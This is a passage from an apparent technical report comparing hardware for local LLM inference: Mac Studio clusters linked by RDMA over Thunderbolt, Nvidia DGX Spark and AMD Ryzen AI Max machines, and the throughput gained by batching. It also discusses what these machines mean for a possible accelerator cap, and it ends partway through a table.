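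Around the end of 2024, EXO Labs built an early Mac cluster from eight Mac minis with M4 Pro chips and 64 GB of memory each, 512 GB in total. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* gives results for three models at 4 bits. The ceilings in the table are for a hypothetical single Mac mini with enough memory for the whole model, assuming 4.5 bits per parameter and the M4 Pro's memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second.

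| Model | Active parameters | Ceiling at one Mac mini's bandwidth (tokens/s) | Measured on eight (tokens/s) | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 13 | 5.37 | 2.9 s |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 7 | 3.89 | 3.1 s |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 1.2 | 0.88 | 29.7 s |

All three speeds are below what one machine's bandwidth would allow, so the other seven machines added memory but did not make generation faster. Llama 70B takes about 40 GB at this precision and would have fitted on one Mac mini. DeepSeek V3 ran faster than Llama 70B despite being almost ten times as large, because it uses about half as many parameters per token.

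### Dividing every layer

In tensor parallelism, every machine holds a slice of every layer. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 8,000 numbers by a matrix. One machine can hold the part of the matrix that applies to the first 4,000 numbers, and a second machine can hold the rest. They multiply at the same time, and each produces a list of partial results. The sum of the two lists is the layer's output, which both machines need before they can continue.

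Each machine now reads only half the active parameters for each token, so the bandwidths effectively add up. Four M3 Ultras together have about 3.3 TB per second of memory bandwidth, almost the same as one H100.

The disadvantage is that the machines have to exchange partial results often. A common arrangement needs two exchanges per layer, one after the attention step and one after the experts. If DeepSeek V3's 61 layers work this way, the machines have to stop for an exchange 122 times for every token. Each message is only about 14 KB and takes around 2 microseconds to send, so the delay before it starts to arrive matters more than the sending time.

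### What RDMA changed

Data sent between Macs over Thunderbolt ordinarily goes through the operating system's network software on both machines, as it would over Ethernet. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the Thunderbolt controller copies the data straight into memory that the receiving program has set aside. Apple added RDMA over Thunderbolt in macOS 26.2, in December 2025. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, reports a delay of 300 microseconds before the change and under 50 after it.

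The effect on DeepSeek V3.1, which has the same structure as V3, is easy to estimate. One M3 Ultra generated 21.1 tokens per second in Geerling's test, or one every 47 milliseconds. Suppose that two machines divide this work perfectly and need 23.7 milliseconds each. The 122 exchanges add

122 × 300 microseconds = 36.6 milliseconds without RDMA, or

122 × 50 microseconds = 6.1 milliseconds with it.

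| DeepSeek V3.1, perfect division of work | One machine | Two machines | Four machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 microseconds per exchange | 21 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s |
| 50 microseconds per exchange | 21 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s | 56 tokens/s |

With a delay of 300 microseconds, two Macs run the model more slowly than one, and four only match the speed of one. At 50 microseconds, two are faster than one, and four are faster still.

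The real difference may be larger than this. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, got 25 tokens per second from Kimi K2 Thinking on four machines with RDMA and gives 5 for a standard connection. The difference is 160 milliseconds per token. Kimi K2 also has 61 layers, so if the software divided the model the same way both times, each exchange took about 1.3 milliseconds longer over the standard connection. Four machines adding up their results over an ordinary network may need several messages in a row for each exchange, which would explain why the figure is so far above 300 microseconds.

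The delay with RDMA also seems to be much shorter than 50 microseconds. In *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support*, forum user leman relayed reports of 5 to 9 microseconds between Macs. Hellas' *Bonus Round I* also questions the 50-microsecond figure, citing its author's measurement of about 7 microseconds between Linux computers with the same generation of Thunderbolt controller.

The cluster is several computers with separate memories that exchange messages quickly, so accounts that describe the linked memory as one giant pool are misleading. According to Apple's developer technical note *TN3205*, the Thunderbolt version of RDMA only supports sending and receiving, so one Mac can't write into another's memory by itself. A program on the receiving Mac must first set aside space for a message of matching length.

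### The tests of December 2025

Apple showed the feature to the press before releasing it. Engadget's *You can turn a cluster of Macs into an AI supercomputer* describes a demonstration in which four Mac Studios ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. heise's *AI Cluster* reports that the machines had 512 GB each and drew 500 watts at peak, and calculates a price of almost 47,000 euros.

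Jeff Geerling, who tests hardware on YouTube, then published much more detailed results. Apple lent him four Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips. Two had 512 GB of memory and cost $11,699 each, and two had 256 GB and cost $8,099 each. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000, including 4 to 8 TB of storage per machine, which is more than a cluster needs. He compared EXO 1.0, EXO Labs' clustering software, which supports RDMA, with llama.cpp, which divides a model's layers among the machines and doesn't support RDMA. AppleInsider lists many of the speeds from his charts.

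| Model | Software | One machine | Two machines | Four machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | llama.cpp | 20.4 tokens/s | 17.2 tokens/s | 15.2 tokens/s |
| Qwen3 235B | EXO | 19.5 tokens/s | 26.2 tokens/s | 31.9 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) | EXO | 21.1 tokens/s | 27.8 tokens/s | 32.5 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | EXO | does not fit | 21.6 tokens/s | 28.3 tokens/s |

Four machines ran DeepSeek V3.1 about 1.5 times as fast as one, far short of a fourfold gain. Their speed was also well below the 56 tokens per second estimated above.

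The cables are probably not the reason. Going from two machines to four cut the time per token by 5.2 milliseconds, from 36.0 to 30.8. If each machine's share of the divisible work fell from a half to a quarter, that work must take about 21 milliseconds on one machine. Going from one machine to two should then have saved 10.4 milliseconds, minus the time for the exchanges. It saved 11.4, so the exchanges took too little time to show up in these measurements. The same calculation for Qwen3 235B gives about half a millisecond for all the exchanges together. If each exchange took 50 microseconds, DeepSeek's would have taken 6 milliseconds in total, so Geerling's results fit the reports of lower latency better.

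The remaining 26 milliseconds didn't shrink as he added machines. Much of that time probably comes from the mixture-of-experts overhead that also slowed R1 on a single Mac, because every machine has to repeat that work for every layer, however small its share of that layer. If that explanation is right, even a very large cluster of M3 Ultras would have stayed below 40 tokens per second with this software, and faster cables would hardly have helped.

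llama.cpp's losses with Qwen3 235B are also larger than the cables can explain. The second machine added 9 milliseconds per token, but passing 14 KB or less from one machine to the next should take well under one. Most of the loss must come from the way llama.cpp handles the transfer.

Weinbach tested the same configuration, also on loan from Apple. Kimi K2 Thinking took about two seconds to start answering, and the four machines together drew less than 450 watts at peak. At 25 tokens per second, the cluster used at most 18 joules per token, compared with about 10 for R1 on one machine. He doesn't think anyone should buy such a cluster for personal use, since paying a provider per token is cheaper. He sees more value in linking Mac Studios that a company already owns for other work.

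Geerling's prerelease software crashed often enough that he was glad to have a script for restarting the whole cluster. Linpack, a standard supercomputing benchmark, crashed two of the Macs within a minute or so when he ran it over Thunderbolt, even without RDMA. He also found Macs harder to manage than Linux servers. To turn on RDMA, someone has to start each Mac in recovery mode and type a command. He could not install a macOS upgrade over a remote command line and had to click buttons through screen sharing. Thunderbolt plugs don't lock in place, and he doubted they would hold up for long in many settings.

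These are minor annoyances with four machines, but anyone running thousands of Macs in place of data-center hardware would need to automate all of this or hire people to do it. Apple's technical note recommends setting cluster machines to log in automatically and never sleep, partly because a sleeping Mac can't be woken over Thunderbolt.

### A controlled comparison on two Mac minis

*SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of dividing a model on smaller machines, using two linked Mac minis with M4 Pro chips and 64 GB of memory each. The test used a Qwen model at 8 bits, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. This model fits on one Mac mini, so the test shows how clustering affects speed when the extra memory isn't needed.

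| Software and division | Decode, one machine | Decode, two machines | Reading 16,384 tokens, one machine | Reading 16,384 tokens, two machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXO, tensor parallelism | 66.8 tokens/s | 87.0 tokens/s | 18.8 s | 11.2 s |
| mlx-lm, tensor parallelism | 49.3 tokens/s | 63.3 tokens/s | 22.8 s | 13.6 s |
| llama.cpp, pipeline | 40.0 tokens/s | 32.4 tokens/s | 25.0 s | not reported |

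The decode speeds are for a 512-token prompt. Across all prompt lengths, tensor parallelism over RDMA made decode 1.28 to 1.37 times as fast, while llama.cpp's pipeline made it 16 to 20 percent slower. Prompt processing sped up more, to about 1.7 times as fast at 512 tokens and roughly twice as fast with short prompts. Its arithmetic divides cleanly between machines, and each exchange carries the results for many tokens at once, so the delay per exchange matters less.

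Two of the five authors work at EXO Labs, whose software was the fastest, so EXO's lead over the other programs should be treated with some caution. Their affiliation matters less for the comparison between the two ways of dividing a model, because mlx-lm, which is based on Apple's MLX, gained almost as much from the second machine as EXO did. The benchmark code is also public. A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues didn't test more than two machines or a model too large for one.

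### Kimi K3 on four machines

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest model in the previous section's table, has also run on Macs. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* credits the 2026 demonstration to Alex Ziskind, who reviews computers for software developers. He linked four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each and split the model across them with MLX. The cluster processed prompts at about 238 tokens per second and generated text at about 14.7 tokens per second. MindStudio, which sells access to AI tools, reports these speeds second-hand.

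The model he ran was heavily compressed, to 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. MindStudio describes the original as 8-bit, but 1.56 TB for 2.8 trillion parameters is only about 4.5 bits each. The quality loss from compression could be considerable. KOCPC, a technology blog, quotes Unsloth's figures for an even smaller 594 GB version, which kept about 79 percent of the original's top-1 accuracy while perplexity rose from 1.46 to 2.58. The 817 GB version should do better, but MindStudio gives no measurement. Four 512 GB machines can hold the original if the user raises the GPU memory limit on each, but generation would probably be slower because each token would require reading almost twice as many bytes.

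Even the compressed model generated tokens far more slowly than memory bandwidth should allow. At 2.3 bits each, 104 billion active parameters take about 30 GB. The machines were probably M3 Ultras, because MindStudio says Apple has discontinued them. If so, their combined bandwidth would allow about 108 tokens per second, roughly seven times the measured speed. Prompt processing came much closer to the hardware's limit, at almost half the four chips' combined arithmetic speed. As with DeepSeek V3.1, most of the decode time must have gone to something other than reading parameters, and unpacking such compressed weights may have added to it.

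Ziskind also had the cluster build a web application, which took about four hours. A cloud service finished the same task in about 15 minutes, but it used different models, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, so the comparison isn't only about hardware. His four Macs cost around $16,000 each, more than $60,000 in total.

People who can't afford four Mac Studios can let the software read experts from the internal drive, at the low speeds described earlier. Willison (2026) reports that one user ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in 96 GB of memory on an M2 Max laptop.

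### Apple's claim of "up to 3x" for the M5 generation

Apple says that four of the new Mac Studios run AI inference up to three times as fast as one. The retailer ARP's *Mac Studio* page reproduces the test conditions. In July 2026, Apple compared one preproduction M5 Ultra machine with four, each cabled to the other three. Apple measured how long each setup took to finish summarizing a 32,000-token prompt with a dense 72-billion-parameter model.

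These conditions favour a cluster. Summarizing a long text is mostly prompt processing, which gained more than decode from the second machine in SiliconBench, and the model is dense, which avoids the mixture-of-experts overhead. Processing the prompt takes at least 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 33 to 39 seconds on one M5 Ultra at the arithmetic speed estimated in the previous section, so cutting the wait to a third is worthwhile. For long answers from a mixture-of-experts model, Geerling's gain of 1.5 times is still the better guide to how much four machines would help.

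A 72-billion-parameter model also fits easily on one 512 GB machine. For such models, clustering gives one user a faster answer but lowers total output. Four separate Macs could finish four summaries in the time the cluster needs for three, at best. The loss is greater for DeepSeek V3.1. Four separate 512 GB machines would generate a combined 84 or so tokens per second for four users, while a cluster generates 32.5 for one user. An estimate of how much inference Macs could add under an accelerator cap should therefore count them as separate machines wherever the model fits on one. Clusters are useful mainly for running models that are too large for a single Mac.

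Meta worked with Apple so that its Muse Spark Open model can run on two clustered 512 GB M5 Ultra machines, according to MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* (2026). Meta released the model in October 2026 and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. The article doesn't report how fast the model runs on the two machines.

Macs with different chips can also work together. An Apple support engineer confirmed in a developer forum thread, *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*, that an M5 Pro laptop should work with an M3 Ultra Mac Studio over RDMA. But if the software divides each layer equally between them, the faster machine has to wait for the slower one at every exchange.

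EXO Labs has tried dividing the work by phase instead. As Willison describes it, an Nvidia DGX Spark processes the prompt and an M3 Ultra writes the answer. The Spark sends the KV cache over 10-gigabit Ethernet, and it can send the early layers' part while calculating the later ones. This made sense because the Spark has about four times the M3 Ultra's arithmetic speed but a third of its memory bandwidth. The M5 Ultra probably exceeds the Spark in both, so its owners have less reason to add a Spark.

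### Why clusters stay small

Apple's technical note describes RDMA over Thunderbolt as direct links between pairs of Macs. To get the lowest delay, every Mac must be cabled to every other. A cluster of *n* machines then needs *n* − 1 ports on each Mac and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cables, so four machines need six cables and seven would need 21. Geerling knew of no Thunderbolt 5 switch, the central device that connects many computers in an ordinary network.

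Four machines is the practical maximum for tensor parallelism with direct links between all of them. An M5 Ultra Mac Studio has six Thunderbolt 5 ports, enough for a fully connected cluster of seven. But tensor parallelism requires the model's dimensions to divide evenly among the machines, which according to MindStudio restricts clusters to two, four or eight, and a fully connected cluster of eight would need seven ports on each machine.

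Apple suggests a ring for larger clusters, in which each Mac connects only to two neighbours. RDMA over Thunderbolt can't route data, so the machines in between have to pass messages on. The standard method of adding up results around a ring of eight takes 14 steps. The 122 exchanges for one DeepSeek token would therefore take 12 milliseconds at 7 microseconds per step, or 85 milliseconds at 50 microseconds. Even 12 milliseconds would cancel out the gain from going beyond four machines, because Geerling's results imply that doubling the cluster again would save only 2 to 3 milliseconds per token. Two groups of four might work better, with tensor parallelism inside each group and a pipeline between them. That would provide about 3.8 TB of memory for a model, at roughly the single-user speed of four machines.

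The links are also slow by data-center standards. In a server with eight H100s, each accelerator has 450 GB per second of bandwidth in each direction over Nvidia's NVLink. Each Mac in a cluster of four has three cables, which together carry at most 30 GB per second each way. Geerling saw only about 50 to 60 of the 80 gigabits per second that each cable should carry.

The cables' bandwidth hardly matters for decode, because the messages are so small, but it does matter for long prompts. The partial results for a 10,000-token DeepSeek prompt come to about 143 MB per exchange, or 17 GB over all 122 exchanges. At 7 GB per second, sending them from each machine to each of the others would take 2.5 seconds, and a more efficient method of adding them up could halve that. Two M3 Ultras need at least 14 seconds for the arithmetic, so the exchanges would add relatively little time. Four M5 Ultras could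 in principle finish the arithmetic in about a second and a half, so they might spend as long on the exchanges as on the calculation unless the software overlaps the two. Faster chips therefore make the cables a bigger problem for prompt processing, even though RDMA has mostly solved the problem for decode.

EXO Labs built a larger cluster of eight Mac minis, but that was before Macs supported RDMA. In December 2025, Geerling wrote that he had only seen RDMA clusters of four Macs. He would like Apple to replace some of the Mac Studio's ports with QSFP ports like those on the DGX Spark. These work with network switches, so cluster size would no longer be limited by the need to cable the Macs directly to each other.

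## Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Max

Nvidia and AMD also sell hardware with large unified memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small desktop built around the GB10 chip, and Dell, HP, ASUS and other PC makers sell nearly identical machines under their own names. AMD makes the Ryzen AI Max chips, which companies such as Framework, Corsair and GMKtec put into small desktops, and also sells its own desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo. Both kinds of computer launched with up to 128 GB of memory, a quarter of what the largest Mac Studio has.

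### Specifications and prices

| | DGX Spark (GB10) | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| GPU speed, 32-bit operations per second | 30 trillion | 15 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Operating system | Linux | Windows or Linux | Windows or Linux |
| Price in autumn 2026 | $6,995 | $3,650 | $6,799 to $7,299 |
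| Price per GB of memory | $55 | $29 | $35 to $38 |

The GPU speeds for the GB10 and the 395 come from Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026). Prices for 128 GB machines come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*.

All three chips have a 256-bit connection to memory, which moves 32 bytes at a time. The GB10's memory makes 8,533 million transfers per second, for a total of 273 GB per second. Apple's M4 Max probably uses the same type of memory with a connection twice as wide, and so gets 546 GB per second. Tom's Hardware knows of no other company that makes a unified-memory chip with a connection as wide as those on Apple's Max and Ultra chips.

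The advertised arithmetic speeds are hard to compare. Nvidia gives one petaflop (1,000 trillion operations per second) for the GB10, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes a feature that skips zeros in specially prepared models. At 16 bits, the GB10 performs roughly 100 trillion operations per second, about four times the M3 Ultra's speed and a little less than the estimates for the M5 Ultra. AMD's figure of 132 trillion for the 495 covers the whole chip, including a separate AI processor as well as the GPU. HotHardware's tests found the first Ryzen AI Halo slower than GB10 machines, though the reviewer thought the price difference might make up for that.

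Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 at launch to $4,699 in February 2026 because of limited memory supply, according to NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). That month, a 128 GB AMD machine from GMKtec still cost $2,700 (Saha, 2026, *Nvidia GB10-powered DGX Spark with 128 GB LPDDR5X memory*). Later in the year, Dell was charging about $10,000 for its 4 TB version of the Spark.

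DGX Spark buyers are partly paying for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Developers usually write AI software for CUDA first. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, has less support, and so does Apple's MLX. The DGX Spark can run vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to serve models to many users. Zhang and colleagues found that both handled simultaneous requests much better than llama.cpp did.

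The DGX Spark also has better networking. Its two QSFP ports provide 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB per second, which is two and a half times the speed of a Thunderbolt 5 cable. They support RDMA and can connect to a network switch. Networking on AMD machines varies by manufacturer. GMKtec's 192 GB model has two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports and two USB4 ports that run at up to 80 gigabits per second, according to TechRadar's *Somehow, this $6,399 mini PC is the bargain pick, but why?*.

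### The successors of 2026

AMD's newer chip, the Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495, increases memory capacity by half but memory speed by less than 7 percent. *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026) reported in October that AMD's updated Ryzen AI Halo starts at $7,299 and lets the GPU use up to 160 GB. A dense model that filled that memory would generate at most 1.7 tokens per second, so the extra capacity is useful mostly for mixture-of-experts models.

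GMKtec says its machine can run models with 320 billion parameters, depending on the software and the quantization. At exactly four bits per parameter, such a model would take the GPU's entire 160 GB and leave nothing for the KV cache. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, takes 178 GB. To run it, owners would need a more compressed version or a way to give the GPU more than 160 GB.

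Nvidia, by contrast, introduced a 64 GB version of the DGX Spark in October 2026 for $4,999, $1,000 more than the 128 GB version cost at launch (ASCII.jp, *NVIDIA、64GB版「DGX Spark」約79万円から 128GB版の発売時より高価格に*, 2026). Both versions have the same chip and network ports.

Nvidia also offers nearly the same chip in Windows computers as the RTX Spark. Laptops came first, and compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on 18 November, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*. The desktops have up to 128 GB of memory and run CUDA software, but Nvidia's announcement lists only 10-gigabit Ethernet. The laptop in Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* has slightly faster memory, which would give about 300 GB per second if the connection is still 256 bits wide. None of the machines on sale comes close to the Mac Studio's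 bandwidth. Nvidia has confirmed two later chips for the series, N2X and N3 (Richard, 2026, *NVIDIA Confirms RTX Spark Roadmap Featuring Future N2X, N3 Series Chips Coming*).

### Comparisons with a Mac Studio

The 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, a popular dense model, takes 17 to 18 GB, according to Xataka, so it fits on all of these machines. The table gives its maximum speeds, calculated from the machines' arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and real speeds will be lower.

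| Qwen 3.8 27B at 4 bits | Prefill: shortest time for 10,000 tokens | Decode ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 5 seconds | 16 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 21 seconds | 47 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 4 to 5 seconds | 69 tokens/s |

In 2025, a buyer had to choose between fast prefill on a DGX Spark and fast decode on a Mac. The M5 Ultra removed most of the Spark's prefill advantage, at least when comparing single machines. This fits the Tom's Hardware agent test described earlier, which the Mac finished in just under half the time a GB10 machine took.

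The same reviewers compared the 256 GB Mac with two linked GB10 machines, which also have 256 GB in total. Together, the two GB10s have about 1.5 times the M5 Ultra's arithmetic speed and a little under half its bandwidth, so they should be faster at prefill and slower at decode.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the pair processed prompts faster at every length. The Mac generated tokens faster, even though it was running llama.cpp and the pair had settings that enthusiasts had tuned for this model. The reviewers expected the pair to finish a typical agent step sooner, because agents spend so much of their time processing prompts. When they switched the Mac to the TensorFold engine, its prefill speed came much closer to the pair's and its lead in decode speed grew.

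With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, the pair needed less than five minutes for the longest prompts, while the Mac took 10 to 25. The pair also generated tokens much faster, despite having less bandwidth. It ran TensorFold with speculative decoding, and the Mac could use neither with this model, so the result is weak evidence about the chips themselves. It does show a practical advantage of CUDA, because someone had already written fast software for a new model on Nvidia's hardware while Mac owners were still waiting for it.

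The Mac in these tests cost about $12,300. Tom's Hardware reported that a pair of GB10 machines costs $15,000 or more, and that the pair it tested costs $20,000.

In late 2025, Geerling made a similar comparison with the older M3 Ultra. One Mac was faster and more efficient than two Dell GB10 machines, and it outperformed his cluster of Framework desktops with AMD chips while using half the power. He based these overall judgements on several benchmarks, some of which did not involve language models.

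### Running a 404 GB model on 128 GB machines

The 4-bit version of DeepSeek R1 that Dave Lee ran on one M3 Ultra takes 404 GB, so it needs at least four DGX Sparks or Ryzen AI Max+ 395 machines with 128 GB each. Four are enough only if the GPUs can use most of that memory. If each GPU could use 110 GB, four machines would have 36 GB left for the cache and working space. If each could use only 96 GB, the model would need five machines. Three of AMD's 192 GB machines would also be enough, since their GPUs can use 480 GB in total.

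| Setup for DeepSeek R1 (404 GB) | How the model is divided | Decode ceiling | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four DGX Sparks | by layers | 12 tokens/s | $28,000 |
| Four DGX Sparks | every layer | 50 tokens/s, before delays | $28,000 |
| Four Ryzen AI Max+ 395 machines | by layers | 12 tokens/s | $14,600 |
| Three Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495 machines | by layers | 12 tokens/s | $20,400 to $21,900 |
| One M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | not divided | 37 tokens/s | $11,699 in December 2025 |

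The Mac's price includes 8 TB of storage and dates from before most of the price increases. Four DGX Sparks would have cost $16,000 at launch, so the Mac was cheaper then too.

If the software assigns whole layers to each machine, the DGX Spark and Ryzen AI Max can run at only a third of the M3 Ultra's maximum speed. Splitting every layer across four DGX Sparks would combine their bandwidth, but they would probably generate well under 50 tokens per second. In Geerling's tests of DeepSeek V3.1, about 26 milliseconds of the time per token stayed constant as he added Macs. With the same overhead, four DGX Sparks would generate about 24 tokens per second, compared with 21 for one M3 Ultra. Software written for CUDA may well have less overhead, but nobody measured it in these comparisons.

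In Nvidia's own test, two linked 64 GB machines ran Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model, up to 1.7 times as fast as one, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、メモリ半分の64GB版「DGX Spark」を4,999ドルで投入。2台連結で使いやすいアシスタントも* (2026). This suggests that the links work well, but the figure is a manufacturer's best case.

Four DGX Sparks would be faster at prefill. At full arithmetic speed, they could together process a 10,000-token prompt for R1 in about two seconds, compared with at least 28 seconds on the M3 Ultra and 5 to 6 on the M5 Ultra. Each machine would also have to send about 26 GB if the partial results were added up efficiently, which would take about one second at 25 GB per second.

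The AMD machines are cheaper, but slow networking limits clusters of them. Sending the same 26 GB over 10-gigabit Ethernet would take 21 seconds. Decode would also be slow. If each of the 122 exchanges per token took 300 microseconds, as on Macs without RDMA, four Ryzen AI Max+ 395 machines could generate at most 17 tokens per second, even with every layer split across them. Owners would do better with models that fit on one machine, such as Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, which takes about 90 GB.

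### How PCs with gaming graphics cards differ

A gaming graphics card has more bandwidth than any of these computers but far less memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has only 32 GB, which it reads at about 1,800 GB per second, more than six times as fast as a DGX Spark. Its arithmetic speed is about twice the Spark's. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) measured decode speed with long prompts when a model is too large for the card's memory.

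| Model | RTX 5090, all on the card | RTX 5090, partly in the PC's memory | M3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion | 151 tokens/s (6-bit) | – | 55 tokens/s (4-bit) |
| Llama 70B | 46.5 tokens/s (3-bit) | 2.3 tokens/s (4-bit) | 13.1 tokens/s (4-bit) |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 76.1 tokens/s (2-bit) | 4.7 tokens/s (4-bit) | 49.1 tokens/s (4-bit) |

The 4-bit version of Llama 70B left a quarter of the model in the PC's main memory, which made the card 20 times slower than with the 3-bit version. Each token took 435 milliseconds. Reading the three-quarters on the card should take less than 20 milliseconds, so almost all the time went to the remaining quarter.

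Several cards can share a model, but holding R1 would take 13 of them. At up to 575 watts each, they could draw more than 7 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary household socket can supply. Gaming cards are therefore the better choice for small models, and HotHardware notes that most of the models Nvidia recommends for the 64 GB DGX Spark would run faster on a 16 GB card.

### What the rivals mean for an accelerator cap

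Three companies now design chips for this kind of computer, and their products are close substitutes for running models of up to about 100 GB. Restricting only Macs would therefore not stop anyone from running such a model at home. The Mac Studio is the only one of these machines that can run a model of around 400 GB by itself. Buyers of the others would need three to five computers and more technical skill.

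Unlike Apple, Nvidia and AMD also sell data-center accelerators. If a cap cut their accelerator sales, they would have a reason to make more small computers instead, and Nvidia's customers could keep using their CUDA software. But a regulator enforcing the cap would already be dealing with both companies and could ask them to report sales of their smaller chips too. That would be simpler than tracking the many PC makers, since every DGX Spark, and every copy of it, needs a GB10 from Nvidia. Apple wouldn't deal with the regulator in this way unless the rules named its products.

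All three suppliers also depend on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their main chips and on the same few companies for memory. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the memory in DGX Sparks and AMD's 192 GB machines comes from wafers that memory makers would otherwise use for HBM. A cap that reduced demand for HBM could therefore free up memory for these computers, which it doesn't cover.

Nvidia's DGX Station is a desktop computer with up to 748 GB of memory and an advertised speed of 20 petaflops at 4-bit precision, 20 times the DGX Spark's, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026). Its GB300 chip is a desktop version of one that Nvidia sells in server racks. A cap that applied only to servers would not cover the DGX Station, but one that counted chips by design or arithmetic speed could include it and still leave out the DGX Spark.

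## Serving many requests: a Mac Studio against a data-center server

In February 2025, users of DeepSeek's own service received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average. A month later, Dave Lee's Mac Studio ran R1 at 17 to 18 tokens per second, so a single user would hardly have noticed the difference. But DeepSeek's hardware produced far more in total. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description of its service, each server generated about 14,800 tokens per second while writing answers. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 accelerators (a version of the H100 made for sale in China), so each accelerator generated about 1,850 tokens per second, enough for about 88 people at once at the service's average speed.

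Most published Mac results give the speed for one user, but estimating what Macs could add under an accelerator cap requires the total output per GPU, which NVIDIA's *Running a High Performance GPT-OSS-120B Inference Server with TensorRT-LLM* treats as the measure of economic efficiency.

### How batching raises total output

When an M3 Ultra runs the 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, the GPU reads about 17 GB of parameters for each token, which takes 21 milliseconds, and does 54 billion operations, which take only 2 milliseconds. If ten people send requests at once, the software can read each block of parameters once and use it for all ten people's next tokens. The reading still takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic now takes about as long, but the GPU can do both at the same time. Each person still gets up to 47 tokens per second, and the total rises to about 470.

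After that, extra requests only divide up the same total throughput. The M3 Ultra does 26 trillion operations per second, which limits it to about 480 tokens per second across all requests with this model. The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using the arithmetic speeds and bandwidths given earlier and ignoring the KV cache.

| Qwen 3.8 27B at 4 bits | Ceiling for one user | Requests until arithmetic is the limit | Ceiling for all users |
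|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 16 tokens/s | about 120 | 1,900 tokens/s |
| M3 Ultra | 47 tokens/s | 10 | 480 tokens/s |
| M5 Ultra | 69 tokens/s | 31 to 38 | 2,200 to 2,600 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 190 tokens/s | about 95 | 18,500 tokens/s |

The H100 is four times as fast as the M3 Ultra for one user and 38 times as fast for many users. The DGX Spark is slower than the M3 Ultra for one user, but its maximum speed for many users is almost four times as high. The M5 Ultra's new matrix units matter much more for serving many users than for a single user's decode speed.

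The KV cache lowers these ceilings because each request has its own, and the GPU has to read all of them at every step. When the caches together are as large as the weights, they double the amount the GPU reads per step. The caches also have to fit in memory, which limits data centers too. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares Nvidia's B200 and B300 accelerators with 384 agent sessions running at once, and reports 43 million tokens of KV cache for the B300s and 22 million for the B200s. The B300 has only 50 percent more memory, but the weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory is available for the cache.

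In practice, Macs gain much less from batching than the table allows. oMLX, a program for serving models on Macs, publishes speeds submitted by its users. Nobody checks these results independently, but they are among the few that cover several requests on an Ultra chip. In oMLX's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a 60-core M3 Ultra running a dense model with 32 billion parameters generated 32.8 tokens per second for one request and 58.3 for four. That is a gain of 1.78 times, where the calculation allows almost four. The same machine processed prompts at more than 260 tokens per second, so its arithmetic units had plenty of capacity left. The software was probably handling small batches inefficiently, for example by unpacking the compressed parameters again for each request.

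### Why small batches gain little with many experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests need different experts, so they share much less of the reading. DeepSeek R1 picks 8 of 256 experts in nearly every layer. Suppose that it picks them at random and independently for each token. The chance that one token doesn't use a particular expert is 1 − 8/256, or about 97 percent. The chance that none of 16 tokens uses it is that number to the 16th power, about 60 percent. The other 40 percent of the experts have to be read:

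256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)¹⁶) ≈ 102 experts

Sixteen tokens therefore require nearly thirteen times as many expert reads as one token does. On average, the GPU uses each expert it reads for only 1.26 tokens.

The whole model does slightly better because every token uses certain parameters, such as those in the attention layers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, which implies that about 16.5 billion are shared by all tokens. The table's last column shows how much total output would rise if memory bandwidth were the only limit.

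| Simultaneous tokens | Experts read per layer | Parameters read | Total output compared with one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 billion | 1 |
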